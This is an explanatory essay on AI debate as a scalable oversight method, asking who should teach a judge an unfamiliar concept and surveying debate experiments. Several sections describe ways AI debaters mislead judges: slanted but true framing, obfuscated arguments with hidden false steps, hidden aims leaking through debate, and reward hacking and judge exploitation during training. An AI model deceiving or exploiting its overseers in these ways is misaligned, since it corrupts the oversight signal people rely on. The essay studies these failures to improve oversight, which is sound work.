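# Who should teach the judge in an AI debate: the debaters, a neutral tutor, or rival tutors

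## What does it mean to teach the judge, and who could do it?

Debate is a method from AI safety research for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The judge may be a human or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train models. The models are rewarded based on the judge's verdicts, in the hope that learning to win debates will teach them to tell the truth.

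AI debate runs into trouble when a dispute depends on an idea the judge has never learned. Somebody then has to teach the judge, and the teacher gains some influence over the verdict.

### How a debate runs

The basic protocol has five steps.

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each model states its answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
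5. The winner takes the reward. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one model's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because this judge would already have felt sure twice on incomplete information.

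Neither debater in this exchange lists every consideration for and against the two places. A debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the whole tree because a strong opponent would have taken a better line if one had existed. The paper compares this to the game of Go, where a novice can't find the right move but can tell who won a game between masters by counting the score.

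All of this depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that each model's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. They treat whether it holds as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists much the same condition as a key requirement for debate and describes whether it holds as a major focus of current work.

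### A reading programme and a puzzled judge

Suppose a school gives a reading programme to pupils who scored 20 points below average on a test. On a retest they score 8 points below average, a gain of 12. One debater argues that the programme added about 10 points, and the other argues that it added nothing. The judge has to decide between them but has never heard of regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one. A test score depends on both reading ability and luck, such as a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep or a passage on a familiar subject. The pupils the school picked for their low scores include weak readers and some ordinary readers who had a bad day. Bad luck on the first test does not carry over to the second, so the group's scores move back toward the average even if nobody teaches the pupils anything.

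How far it drifts depends on r, the correlation between the two tests. If r is 1, every pupil keeps the same position relative to the average; if r is 0, the first score tells us nothing about the second. Assume that both tests have the same average and the same spread, and that a straight line describes the relation between them. A group that starts 20 points below average should then land r × 20 points below average on the retest, which gives

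gain expected without any help = (1 − r) × 20.

If r = 0.5, the pupils should gain 10 points on their own, and only 2 of the observed 12 are left for the programme to explain. If r = 0.9, they should gain 2 points on their own, and the programme gets credit for 10. In general the estimated effect is 12 − (1 − r) × 20, or 20r − 8, so each tenth of a point in the correlation moves the answer by 2 points on the test. The debater who says "about 10" is right if the tests are very consistent. The debater who says "nothing" is roughly right if they are noisy, since in a small group chance could easily produce the last 2 points. (A comparison group of similar pupils who went without the programme would settle things more directly. The school did not have one.)

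Suppose the two models now debate. The sceptic says that these pupils would have gained about 10 points without the programme, and the opponent denies it. The dispute has narrowed to one short statement, as the protocol intends, but this judge can't assess it. The judge can check that 20 − 8 = 12 and that (1 − 0.5) × 20 = 10, but can't tell whether the second calculation has anything to do with children and reading tests. To someone who has never met the idea, the sceptic's statement sounds like an excuse, because the pupils had the programme and their scores went up.

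If r is 0.5, the falsehood is that untreated pupils would have stayed about 20 points below average, and it is also more natural to believe than the truth. A statistician could refute it in a sentence, but that wouldn't help with this judge, because a refutation wins a debate only if the judge recognises it as one. So the central claim rests on the unstated assumption that the judge understands the last statement in dispute.

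The mathematics behind debate rests on the same assumption. Irving and colleagues represent the judge by H, a fast procedure that returns yes or no. A debate of two statements about a question q has the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). The first debater wins if there is some argument x for which H returns yes whatever reply y the second debater gives. Longer debates add more alternations, and with enough rounds they can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem says that for any problem in this class, one can *choose* an H for which optimal play gives the right answer. Human overseers can't be designed to fit the problem in this way. In one example from the paper, the debaters disagree about how many primes lie below some enormous number, and they keep halving the disputed range until a single number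 remains for the judge to test. This removes nearly all of the judge's work, but the judge still has to know what a prime is.

In its 2018 summary of the debate proposal, OpenAI conceded that people might judge badly even after the models had narrowed the dispute to the simplest possible facts. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system trained by debate is safe. The judges in their outline rule only on the final sub-problem, but the argument still assumes "good human input", which they expect to be among the hardest requirements to meet.

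They also distinguish random mistakes, which should average out during training, from systematic ones, which should not. A concept gap, where the judge lacks an idea needed to follow the arguments, produces systematic mistakes. A judge who doesn't know about regression to the mean will tend to credit every programme aimed at low scorers for their improvement and blame every programme aimed at high scorers for their decline. Since the verdicts are also the training signal, the models will learn to argue whatever such a judge accepts.

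In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) formally study how much damage a few bad verdicts can do. They construct problems that debaters could learn with only d mistakes under a perfectly reliable judge, and show that k corrupted verdicts force any learner into a number of mistakes that grows like d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from the corrupted ones, the mistake rate eventually settles to the corruption rate, but here it may never do so. These problems are worst cases constructed for the proof, so they are little evidence of how often real training would go this way. A related analysis, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), states its guarantees in terms of how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the human does the check incorrectly, and both rates have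 to be supplied for each application. There is no reason to expect the second rate to be small when the judge lacks the concept.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

Many gaps in a judge's knowledge can be filled without a teacher. The judge of the reading programme doesn't know the value of r or why it matters. A debater can quote the value from the test's manual, and if the quotation is genuine, that settles that part of the dispute. But a judge who doesn't understand why r matters can't tell which side "r = 0.9" supports. It supports the side that credits the programme, though a beginner could easily reason that the two tests agree closely and so the pupils can't have changed much.

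Most of the early work on debate concerned missing facts. In the one machine experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and the judge, an image classifier, did not. The debaters committed to rival answers and then revealed the image one pixel at a time. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. But the researchers had already trained the judge to recognise digits from a handful of pixels, so it had something like the concept of an 8 and lacked only the evidence. Irving and colleagues describe the design as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) studied debaters who quoted evidence from a text that the judge could not read, so quotations could again fill the gap. Hiding information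 leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, whereas the future gap between people and AI systems will probably include reasoning ability as well.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal debate in which quoting definitions failed to close a concept gap. Two experts debated, with a layperson as judge, whether P and BPP, two classes of problems in theoretical computer science, are probably equal. The rules let them point to snippets of mathematical definitions on Wikipedia. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert never found out what the judge was thinking and so never corrected an easy mistake. For a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that a judge can have a definition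 available and still lack the concept, and that whoever teaches the judge needs some way to hear from them.

A judge can sometimes manage without understanding the concept. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long proof that depends on an inference in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Both sides agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One side denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this side is wrong, because the conclusion follows from the form of the argument. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

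They also admit that the trick has limits. People routinely reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, and an argument may depend on machinery, such as probabilistic reasoning, that the judge would first have to accept as sound. Persuading the judge of that "might prove to be impossible", they write. Regression to the mean falls between the two cases. Anyone can apply the formula mechanically, but recognising that it applies to these pupils, whom the school selected *because* their scores were low, takes understanding. Some concepts may be even harder to teach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions ideas that have no succinct description in words and that one can learn only from experience, so no teacher could convey them in a lesson of a few paragraphs.

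### Who could give the lesson

One answer is to educate judges before any debate begins. Irving and Askell ask whether training makes people better judges, and cite forecasting research in which a brief course in probability improved people's predictions even one or two years later. Such a course is attractive because no debater has a stake in it yet. But it cannot cover every idea that a system more capable than its overseers might raise. Somebody has to teach the rest during the debate, when what the judge is taught affects who wins.

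A teacher who says only true things can still sway the judge. For example, an honest lesson on regression to the mean could take its examples from short, noisy quizzes, where low scorers typically recover half the distance to the average. That lesson would leave the judge inclined to dismiss the reading programme. If the examples came instead from long, consistent examinations, where low scorers typically recover a tenth of the distance, the judge would be inclined to credit the programme. Framing is the choice of definition, example, emphasis or order that changes what a judge concludes from true statements.

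Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) formalize this kind of freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They argue that even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, the models may still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They model an agent that pursues a hidden aim while keeping its performance on the official task acceptable. In their version of debate, a debater can shade its reports slightly without hurting its chance of winning, and the information it slips to the judge about an unrelated matter adds up over the rounds. They study leaked information in a mathematical model where nobody learns a concept. If anything, a lesson should be more exposed than the case they study, because the judge reasons from the lesson to the verdict. A slanted lesson could therefore make the verdict wrong, whereas the hidden aim in their model leaves it correct.

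So it matters who the teacher is, what earns the teacher a reward, and who gets to object. There are three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who teaches | What the teacher gains from | Who may contradict the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters as teachers | The two debaters, in their ordinary turns | Winning the verdict | The opposing debater |
| Neutral tutor | One separate model | The judge's grasp of the concept, whichever side wins | Nobody, unless the rules let the debaters object |
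| Rival tutors | Two separate models, one for each side | Victory for its own side | The other tutor |

In the original protocol, the debaters teach the judge by default, since an explanation is just another statement. Irving and colleagues compare this to a trial in which experts explain technical details to a jury with no knowledge of the field. In the reading case, the sceptic would have to use some of a limited number of statements to explain regression to the mean, and the opponent could attack that explanation like any other statement. Some versions of debate add cross-examination, which lets one debater question the other about exactly what a term or claim means.

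A neutral tutor would explain why low scorers drift upward, perhaps test the judge on a few unrelated cases, and leave the value of r and the verdict to the debate. This differs from consultancy, a comparison protocol in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it, because the tutor has no answer to defend. The nearest existing parallel is probably the "warden" in *LLM Wardens* (2026), a third model that follows a conversation in which an adversary is trying to persuade someone. After each turn, the warden either sends that person private advice or stays silent. It cannot block the adversary's messages and never communicates with the adversary. Protecting someone from persuasion is quite different from teaching statistics, but the warden, like the tutor, is outside the contest and can communicate with whoever must decide.

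With rival tutors, the debaters argue about the programme, and each side has a separate model that explains the underlying idea. One tutor would presumably use the noisy quizzes as an example, and the other the consistent examinations. A judge who heard both might notice that both lessons use the same formula and differ only in the value of r they lead the judge to assume, and could then ask the debaters for the real figure. A less able judge might conclude that the tutors disagree about whether regression to the mean exists.

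## What happens when the debaters do the teaching?

As teachers, debaters have the advantage of knowing which part of the concept the dispute depends on, so they can leave out the rest. The judge of the reading programme needs to understand only that pupils whom the school picked for low scores will improve anyway, and that r determines by how much. If the opponent accepts this and disputes only the value of r, the lesson can stop there.

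Each debater also has a motive to expose the other's bad explanations, because it loses the reward if they mislead the judge in the other side's favour. So when the sceptic and the debater who credits the programme accept the same definition of regression to the mean, the judge has some reason to trust it, since a slanted definition would have hurt one of them.

However, the debaters don't have equal reason to teach. This judge starts out inclined to credit the programme, so the debater defending it loses nothing if the judge never learns the concept. The sceptic has to do all the teaching, while the defender can use every statement to attack.

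### Physics problems and lay judges

A team at OpenAI tested this in the second half of 2019, with human experts standing in for very capable AI systems (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The team started from the problem that a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson will give lazy and incorrect answers. In each debate, one expert defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

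The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team had also tried debates about texts that only the debaters could read in full. They settled on physics partly because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judges. According to *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, judges had to show that they reasoned well by getting all five questions right on a critical reasoning test, and that they had a gap in their grasp of physics concepts by getting at least one easy physics problem wrong.

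In the first debates, debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to compare online workers' verdicts with the answers people gave before reading anything or after reading a single explanation. They dropped that plan when even smart, motivated judges, who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a problem, did not reliably reach the right answer. The follow-up gives no accuracy rate to compare with the 90% target. The work is useful mainly for its account of how honest experts lost and what the team changed each time.

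Dishonest debaters often ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. So the team replaced free text with a fixed structure. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round concerns a single disputed objection. This repeats until the dispute is very narrow, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

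A debater could also win by controlling how the judge looked at the problem. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often divided a problem in the wrong way, then filled the parts with statements that were individually true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they built their own case. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time and gave each room to argue for their own answer as well as attack the other's.

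Barnes and Christiano later added a rule for true claims that leave a false overall impression. Every round includes the further question of which answer looks better given everything the debaters said in it, and the honest debater can contest that question instead of any single claim. The rule matters for teaching because a slanted lesson may contain no false sentence to object to.

They also list smaller repairs. Debaters argue about which answer is better, because people can argue endlessly about whether a loosely worded claim is strictly true. A debater gives up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next, which stops one side from raising the same point forever. When one of two linked claims must be false but nobody knows which, a debater may state the probability of one given the other.

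The scoring changed too. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever came closer to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under the new scoring rule, that debater loses more on the one miss in fifty than it gains on the other 49.

### Pinning down what a word means

The fixed structure also limited each argument to 250 characters, which is rarely enough to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. A dishonest debater could therefore claim afterwards to have meant whatever was convenient. The judge couldn't simply punish vagueness, because the honest debater would inevitably be vague too.

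Barnes and colleagues give an example from a debate about a floating iceberg with air trapped inside. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and so the water spills over. But "the iceberg" can mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the total displacement increased. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Volume and displacement are fairly simple ideas, and the team expected this problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

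Their answer was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy a short question and quote the reply to the judge. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't tailor its reply. The judge sees the questioning only if a debater quotes it, so it otherwise takes up none of the judge's time.

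In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or the ice alone. If the copy replies "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If it replies "both", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes and does not sink. If the copy gives different replies when asked again, it has contradicted itself, and the judge can see that without knowing any physics. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can quote the refusal.

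Cross-examination offers a large gain in theory. With debaters of unlimited ability, it extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. There is less evidence that it works in practice. Barnes and colleagues say the rule looked promising in several examples, but they call part of their general argument for it "hand-wavy". They also suspected that the resulting game has no stable solution, because each debater has an incentive to be unpredictable to the copy of itself on the other side while staying consistent with its own copies.

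Nobody can copy a human debater, so the experiments needed substitutes for copying. In one, the debaters could replay the debate from the point where a disputed term was introduced. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate came in to answer.

### A true definition with a misleading limit

Suppose the debater who credits the reading programme explains regression to the mean before the sceptic can. The debater defines it correctly but adds that it matters mainly where luck dominates, as in guessing coin tosses, whereas a reading test measures skill. The definition and the point about coin tosses are both true, but the judge will probably conclude, wrongly, that regression to the mean doesn't affect tests of skill.

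The expected drift is (1 − r) × 20 points, which shrinks steadily as luck plays a smaller part and disappears only when luck plays none. If differences in ability between pupils last from one test to the next, r is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from those differences. If r is 0.7, ability accounts for roughly 70% of the variation and luck for 30%. Even though luck doesn't dominate, the pupils should still gain 0.3 × 20 = 6 points without any help, which is half of the 12 points they gained.

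Repeating the definition won't help the sceptic, since nobody disputes it. The sceptic has to accept the definition, reject the limit, give the rule that replaces it, and apply that rule to these pupils. Within 250 characters, it might write: "The definition is right, but 'mainly where luck dominates' is wrong. Any luck causes drift of (1 − r) × 20 points. At r = 0.7, skill outweighs luck, yet these pupils, picked for low scores, would gain 6 of their 12 points without teaching."

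A statistician would accept that as a full correction. A judge who first heard of the idea a minute ago probably couldn't follow it, because it doesn't explain what r is or why it matters that the school picked these pupils for their low scores. The explanation that would help, about lucky guesses and bad nights' sleep, doesn't fit in the remaining space.

Cross-examination would help with part of this. The sceptic could ask a copy of the opponent whether "where luck dominates" includes a test with r = 0.7. If the copy says yes, the opponent has conceded that the effect applies to a fairly consistent reading test. If it says no, the sceptic can use some short arithmetic to attack the claim that such a test is exempt. Either reply clarifies the phrase, but the judge still has to understand why the arithmetic applies to children and reading.

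The correction may also be slanted, since the sceptic gains from a low r and would rather use 0.5 as its example. (Whether two opposed slants cancel out in general has a theory of its own.)

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The OpenAI work also revealed a problem that none of these rules fixes. Barnes took both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressures in the pipes differ and so one jet should go farther. She was fairly sure that this second argument was wrong, but she couldn't identify the faulty step.

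In what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a few fatal errors, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can only reply that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. That isn't enough to win, because under the rules of the structured debate, an argument counts as sound if the opponent can't point to a flaw.

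A debater can easily construct an argument whose false step is hard to find. To defend a false answer, it picks a related statement that has an even chance of being true. It then claims that the statement is true and that the statement implies its answer. Exactly one of these claims is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, and an opponent who has to guess has less than one chance in a thousand of finding it.

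Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument about one of their physics problems, and it already had about 30 claims. Among the smallest claims, the debaters disagreed most over one that one side put at roughly 100% and the other at roughly 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

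Better teaching would help somewhat, because experts' concepts make arguments shorter. Anyone who understands why perpetual motion is impossible can deal with the two pipes in a sentence or two. Without that concept, the same argument takes many more steps, and each extra step could contain an unnoticed error. But a judge who knew everything both debaters know still couldn't find the faulty step, because the debaters can't find it either.

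An expert's trust in a concept also comes partly from experience, which is hard to set out as an argument. Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts are justified in being 90% confident of many more answers than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

This problem probably doesn't affect the reading dispute, because it has only a few steps and either debater can check them all. It might affect a full evaluation of the programme, which involves several hundred decisions about which pupils to count and how to adjust their scores.

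### An opponent who only has to estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, still divides its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues from that claim. The prover scores when the estimator's later probabilities are inconsistent with its earlier ones in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

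Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among five and doesn't know which one it is. The estimator gives each claim a 20% chance of being false. The prover gets a large reward only if it names a claim for which that estimate is badly off, which it can do only by luck. If it picks a true claim, the estimator is wrong by just 20 percentage points, and by about 4 if the prover does the same thing in the next round. An honest prover that knows the answers can keep choosing the claim where the estimator is furthest from the truth, until the estimator either contradicts itself or matches the human judgment.

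The guarantee for honest provers depends on two assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim it introduces. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρ × ε of changing.

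Suppose a claim holds if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If these are chosen uniformly at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of being discredited, while the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ = 4.

A correct argument that isn't stable loses under this protocol. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety argument relies on prover-estimator debate, regard this as a limit on usefulness rather than on safety, because the protocol then gives no answer instead of a false one. The protocol would not be much use if the correct arguments on most important questions were unstable. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the way an earlier version defined stability. The remaining guarantee is about average performance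 over many questions. The estimator's workload also grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so that number has to stay small.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits for the same class of problems. The opponent can either show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the debater who made it loses at once, or pick one of its claims at random, with odds set by a formula, and continue the debate from there. A debater who says that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion loses, because a single bad paper would overturn the majority. If the debater says two-thirds and the conclusion is false, each random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of landing on a lie.

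Over three rounds with ρ = 4, the chance of catching a liar is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, so repeating the debate a few hundred times would expose almost any false answer. Checking every branch of an argument with 99 claims at each level would take 99³ (about 970,000) checks. The guarantee covers each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does.

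These are mathematical results, and both papers treat human judgment as an oracle that answers any simple enough question. They therefore address how to find the right question to put to the judge. That is easy in the reading case, because the argument has only three steps, all of which must hold. Its sensitivity is only 3, and a random pick would find a bad step at least a third of the time. But the step picked might be the claim that these pupils' scores would have risen without help, which this judge gets wrong.

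Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgment among the problems that future protocols should address. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats the judge as a black box can need substantially fewer human judgments than theirs. Neither analysis covers the effect of a lesson, because a lesson changes the judge.

### What training does to the debaters

The OpenAI debaters were people playing assigned roles, and the honest ones had been told to be honest. In the method Irving and colleagues proposed, training determines how the debaters behave. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model this way at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's verdicts as the reward for training another. The task was competition-style mathematics, so the researchers could measure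 accuracy against known answers, but they didn't use those answers in the debate training.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver, which writes a solution, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. The judge solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

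For comparison, the researchers trained a solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. The judge also became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed steady for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

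The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. This judge did better with a critic than without one, and better still when the solver could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, its accuracy nearly matched the ordinary judge's with a critic alone. The ordinary judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary tests. This gives some support to letting debaters teach, since the weaker judge gained more from reading an explanation attacked and then defended. But the researchers weakened the judge's reasoning in general rather than removing a single concept.

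In some runs the researchers told the critic to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions, and in others to make the strongest case against the solver. After training, the critic behaved in the same adversarial way under either instruction. Similarly, a solver told to give wrong answers ended up giving correct ones after training. So a debater told to teach fairly is unlikely to do so after training that rewards winning.

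In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. This critic made only slow progress in convincing the judge, although a critic trained simply to label solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too erratic.

In early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate, and the researchers now think that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) credits Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence that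 debate training reduces reward hacking, but still describes judge exploitation as an open challenge.

The restriction that worked was a limit of 50 to 150 words on everything after the solver's opening solution. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors in full, even when a longer explanation could plausibly have helped the judge. The judge in their experiment could at least attempt the mathematics without help. But a sceptic with 150 words to introduce regression to the mean, apply it to these pupils and answer the opponent would have to leave something out, and might well omit the explanation the judge needs.

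## Do published debate experiments show that judges learn?

A judge can reach the right verdict without understanding the dispute. In the reading programme debate, the judge might side with the sceptic because the sceptic sounded more careful or the opponent dodged a question, and still not know why low scorers drift upward. A judge who understands regression to the mean could also get the verdict wrong by believing a false figure for r. To test whether a debate taught the judge anything, experimenters have to ask a new question that calls for the same concept and have the judge answer it without the debaters' help.

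Almost all debate experiments end when the judge gives a verdict. None of the experiments below varied who explains a concept to the judge, and a search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no others that did, although an older one may exist. The published work therefore offers only indirect evidence about who should teach the judge. It shows what judges lacked, how much a debate helped them and, in one recent study, how they answered a related question that nobody had debated.

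### One expert or two

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, a single-expert baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researchers pick at random which of two answers the expert argues for, so the expert defends the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model trained on people's ratings learns to sound right to people who can't check its answers. Michael and colleagues allowed the consultant twice as much text per round as each debater, so that one consultant could tell the judge as much as two debaters.

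The questions concerned science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters, which the experts had read and the judges had not. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the two methods were equally good). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to show a difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived them in 40% of cases.

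These judges picked up mostly the plot of a story, and the debaters needed to reveal only about 3.5% of the text on average. The design also ruled out any check on how much the judges had learned, because each person could judge only one question about each story. This rule was meant to stop information leaking from one debate into the next. It was sensible for measuring verdicts, but a second question about the same story would have tested learning.

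Judges got about two dozen of the human debates wrong, and the researchers tagged each one with every cause that applied. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater played to a false intuition. A false intuition would also mislead the judge of the reading programme. But the 29% represents only about seven debates, so it deserves little weight.

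Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Julian Michael summarised their results later that year in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Human judges again did better with debate than with consultancy, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Under consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate, but Michael noted that the AI judge there believed the consultant about 90% of the time and so was very easy to exploit. His own group then trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy, and debate was still the only method under which stronger advocates clearly led to better verdicts.

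### When nothing is hidden from the judge

All of these judges lacked access to a text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested judges who lacked skill. The study used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included college exams, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and school mathematics, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models of varying ability served as judges.

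Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the researchers acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline because half of all consultants argue for a wrong answer. Double consultancy, in which two models argue for opposing answers without hearing each other, is a stricter comparison. The judge's accuracy without help is a more informative baseline. When the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, three of the four judges did better with a debate than alone, although all four did best when they read the article themselves.

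When nothing was hidden from the judge, the benefit mostly disappeared. On the five text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than without one (p = 0.037). For Gemini Pro 1.0, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. On the task with images, the difference was also not significant (p = 0.11).

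A judge who can't solve a graduate science problem is much closer to our puzzled judge than one who hasn't read a short story. If the debaters had been teaching these judges what they needed, the judges should have beaten their unaided scores fairly easily. Judges also did not do significantly better or worse with three rounds of debate than with one, which is odd if they were learning, since a second attempt at an explanation usually helps a learner. Kenton and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation. They suspect that developers tune models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for them. The judges were also weak by current standards, so the small effects may not carry over to newer models.

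Another result from this 2024 study is relevant to any arrangement with a single source of explanation. When the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, the judge found it equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

### Checking a critic's point or taking its word

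*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why an opponent helps some weak judges and not others, based on five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, there is no critic. The proposer still defends its own solution and never has to argue for one it would have rejected.

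The problems included 976 from programming contests and 120 from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which weights recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones equally, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly.

In three of the five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14.0 to 15.7 points. One of these gains shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference (+1.4 and −0.2 points). Most of the improvement came from judges who stopped approving wrong solutions.

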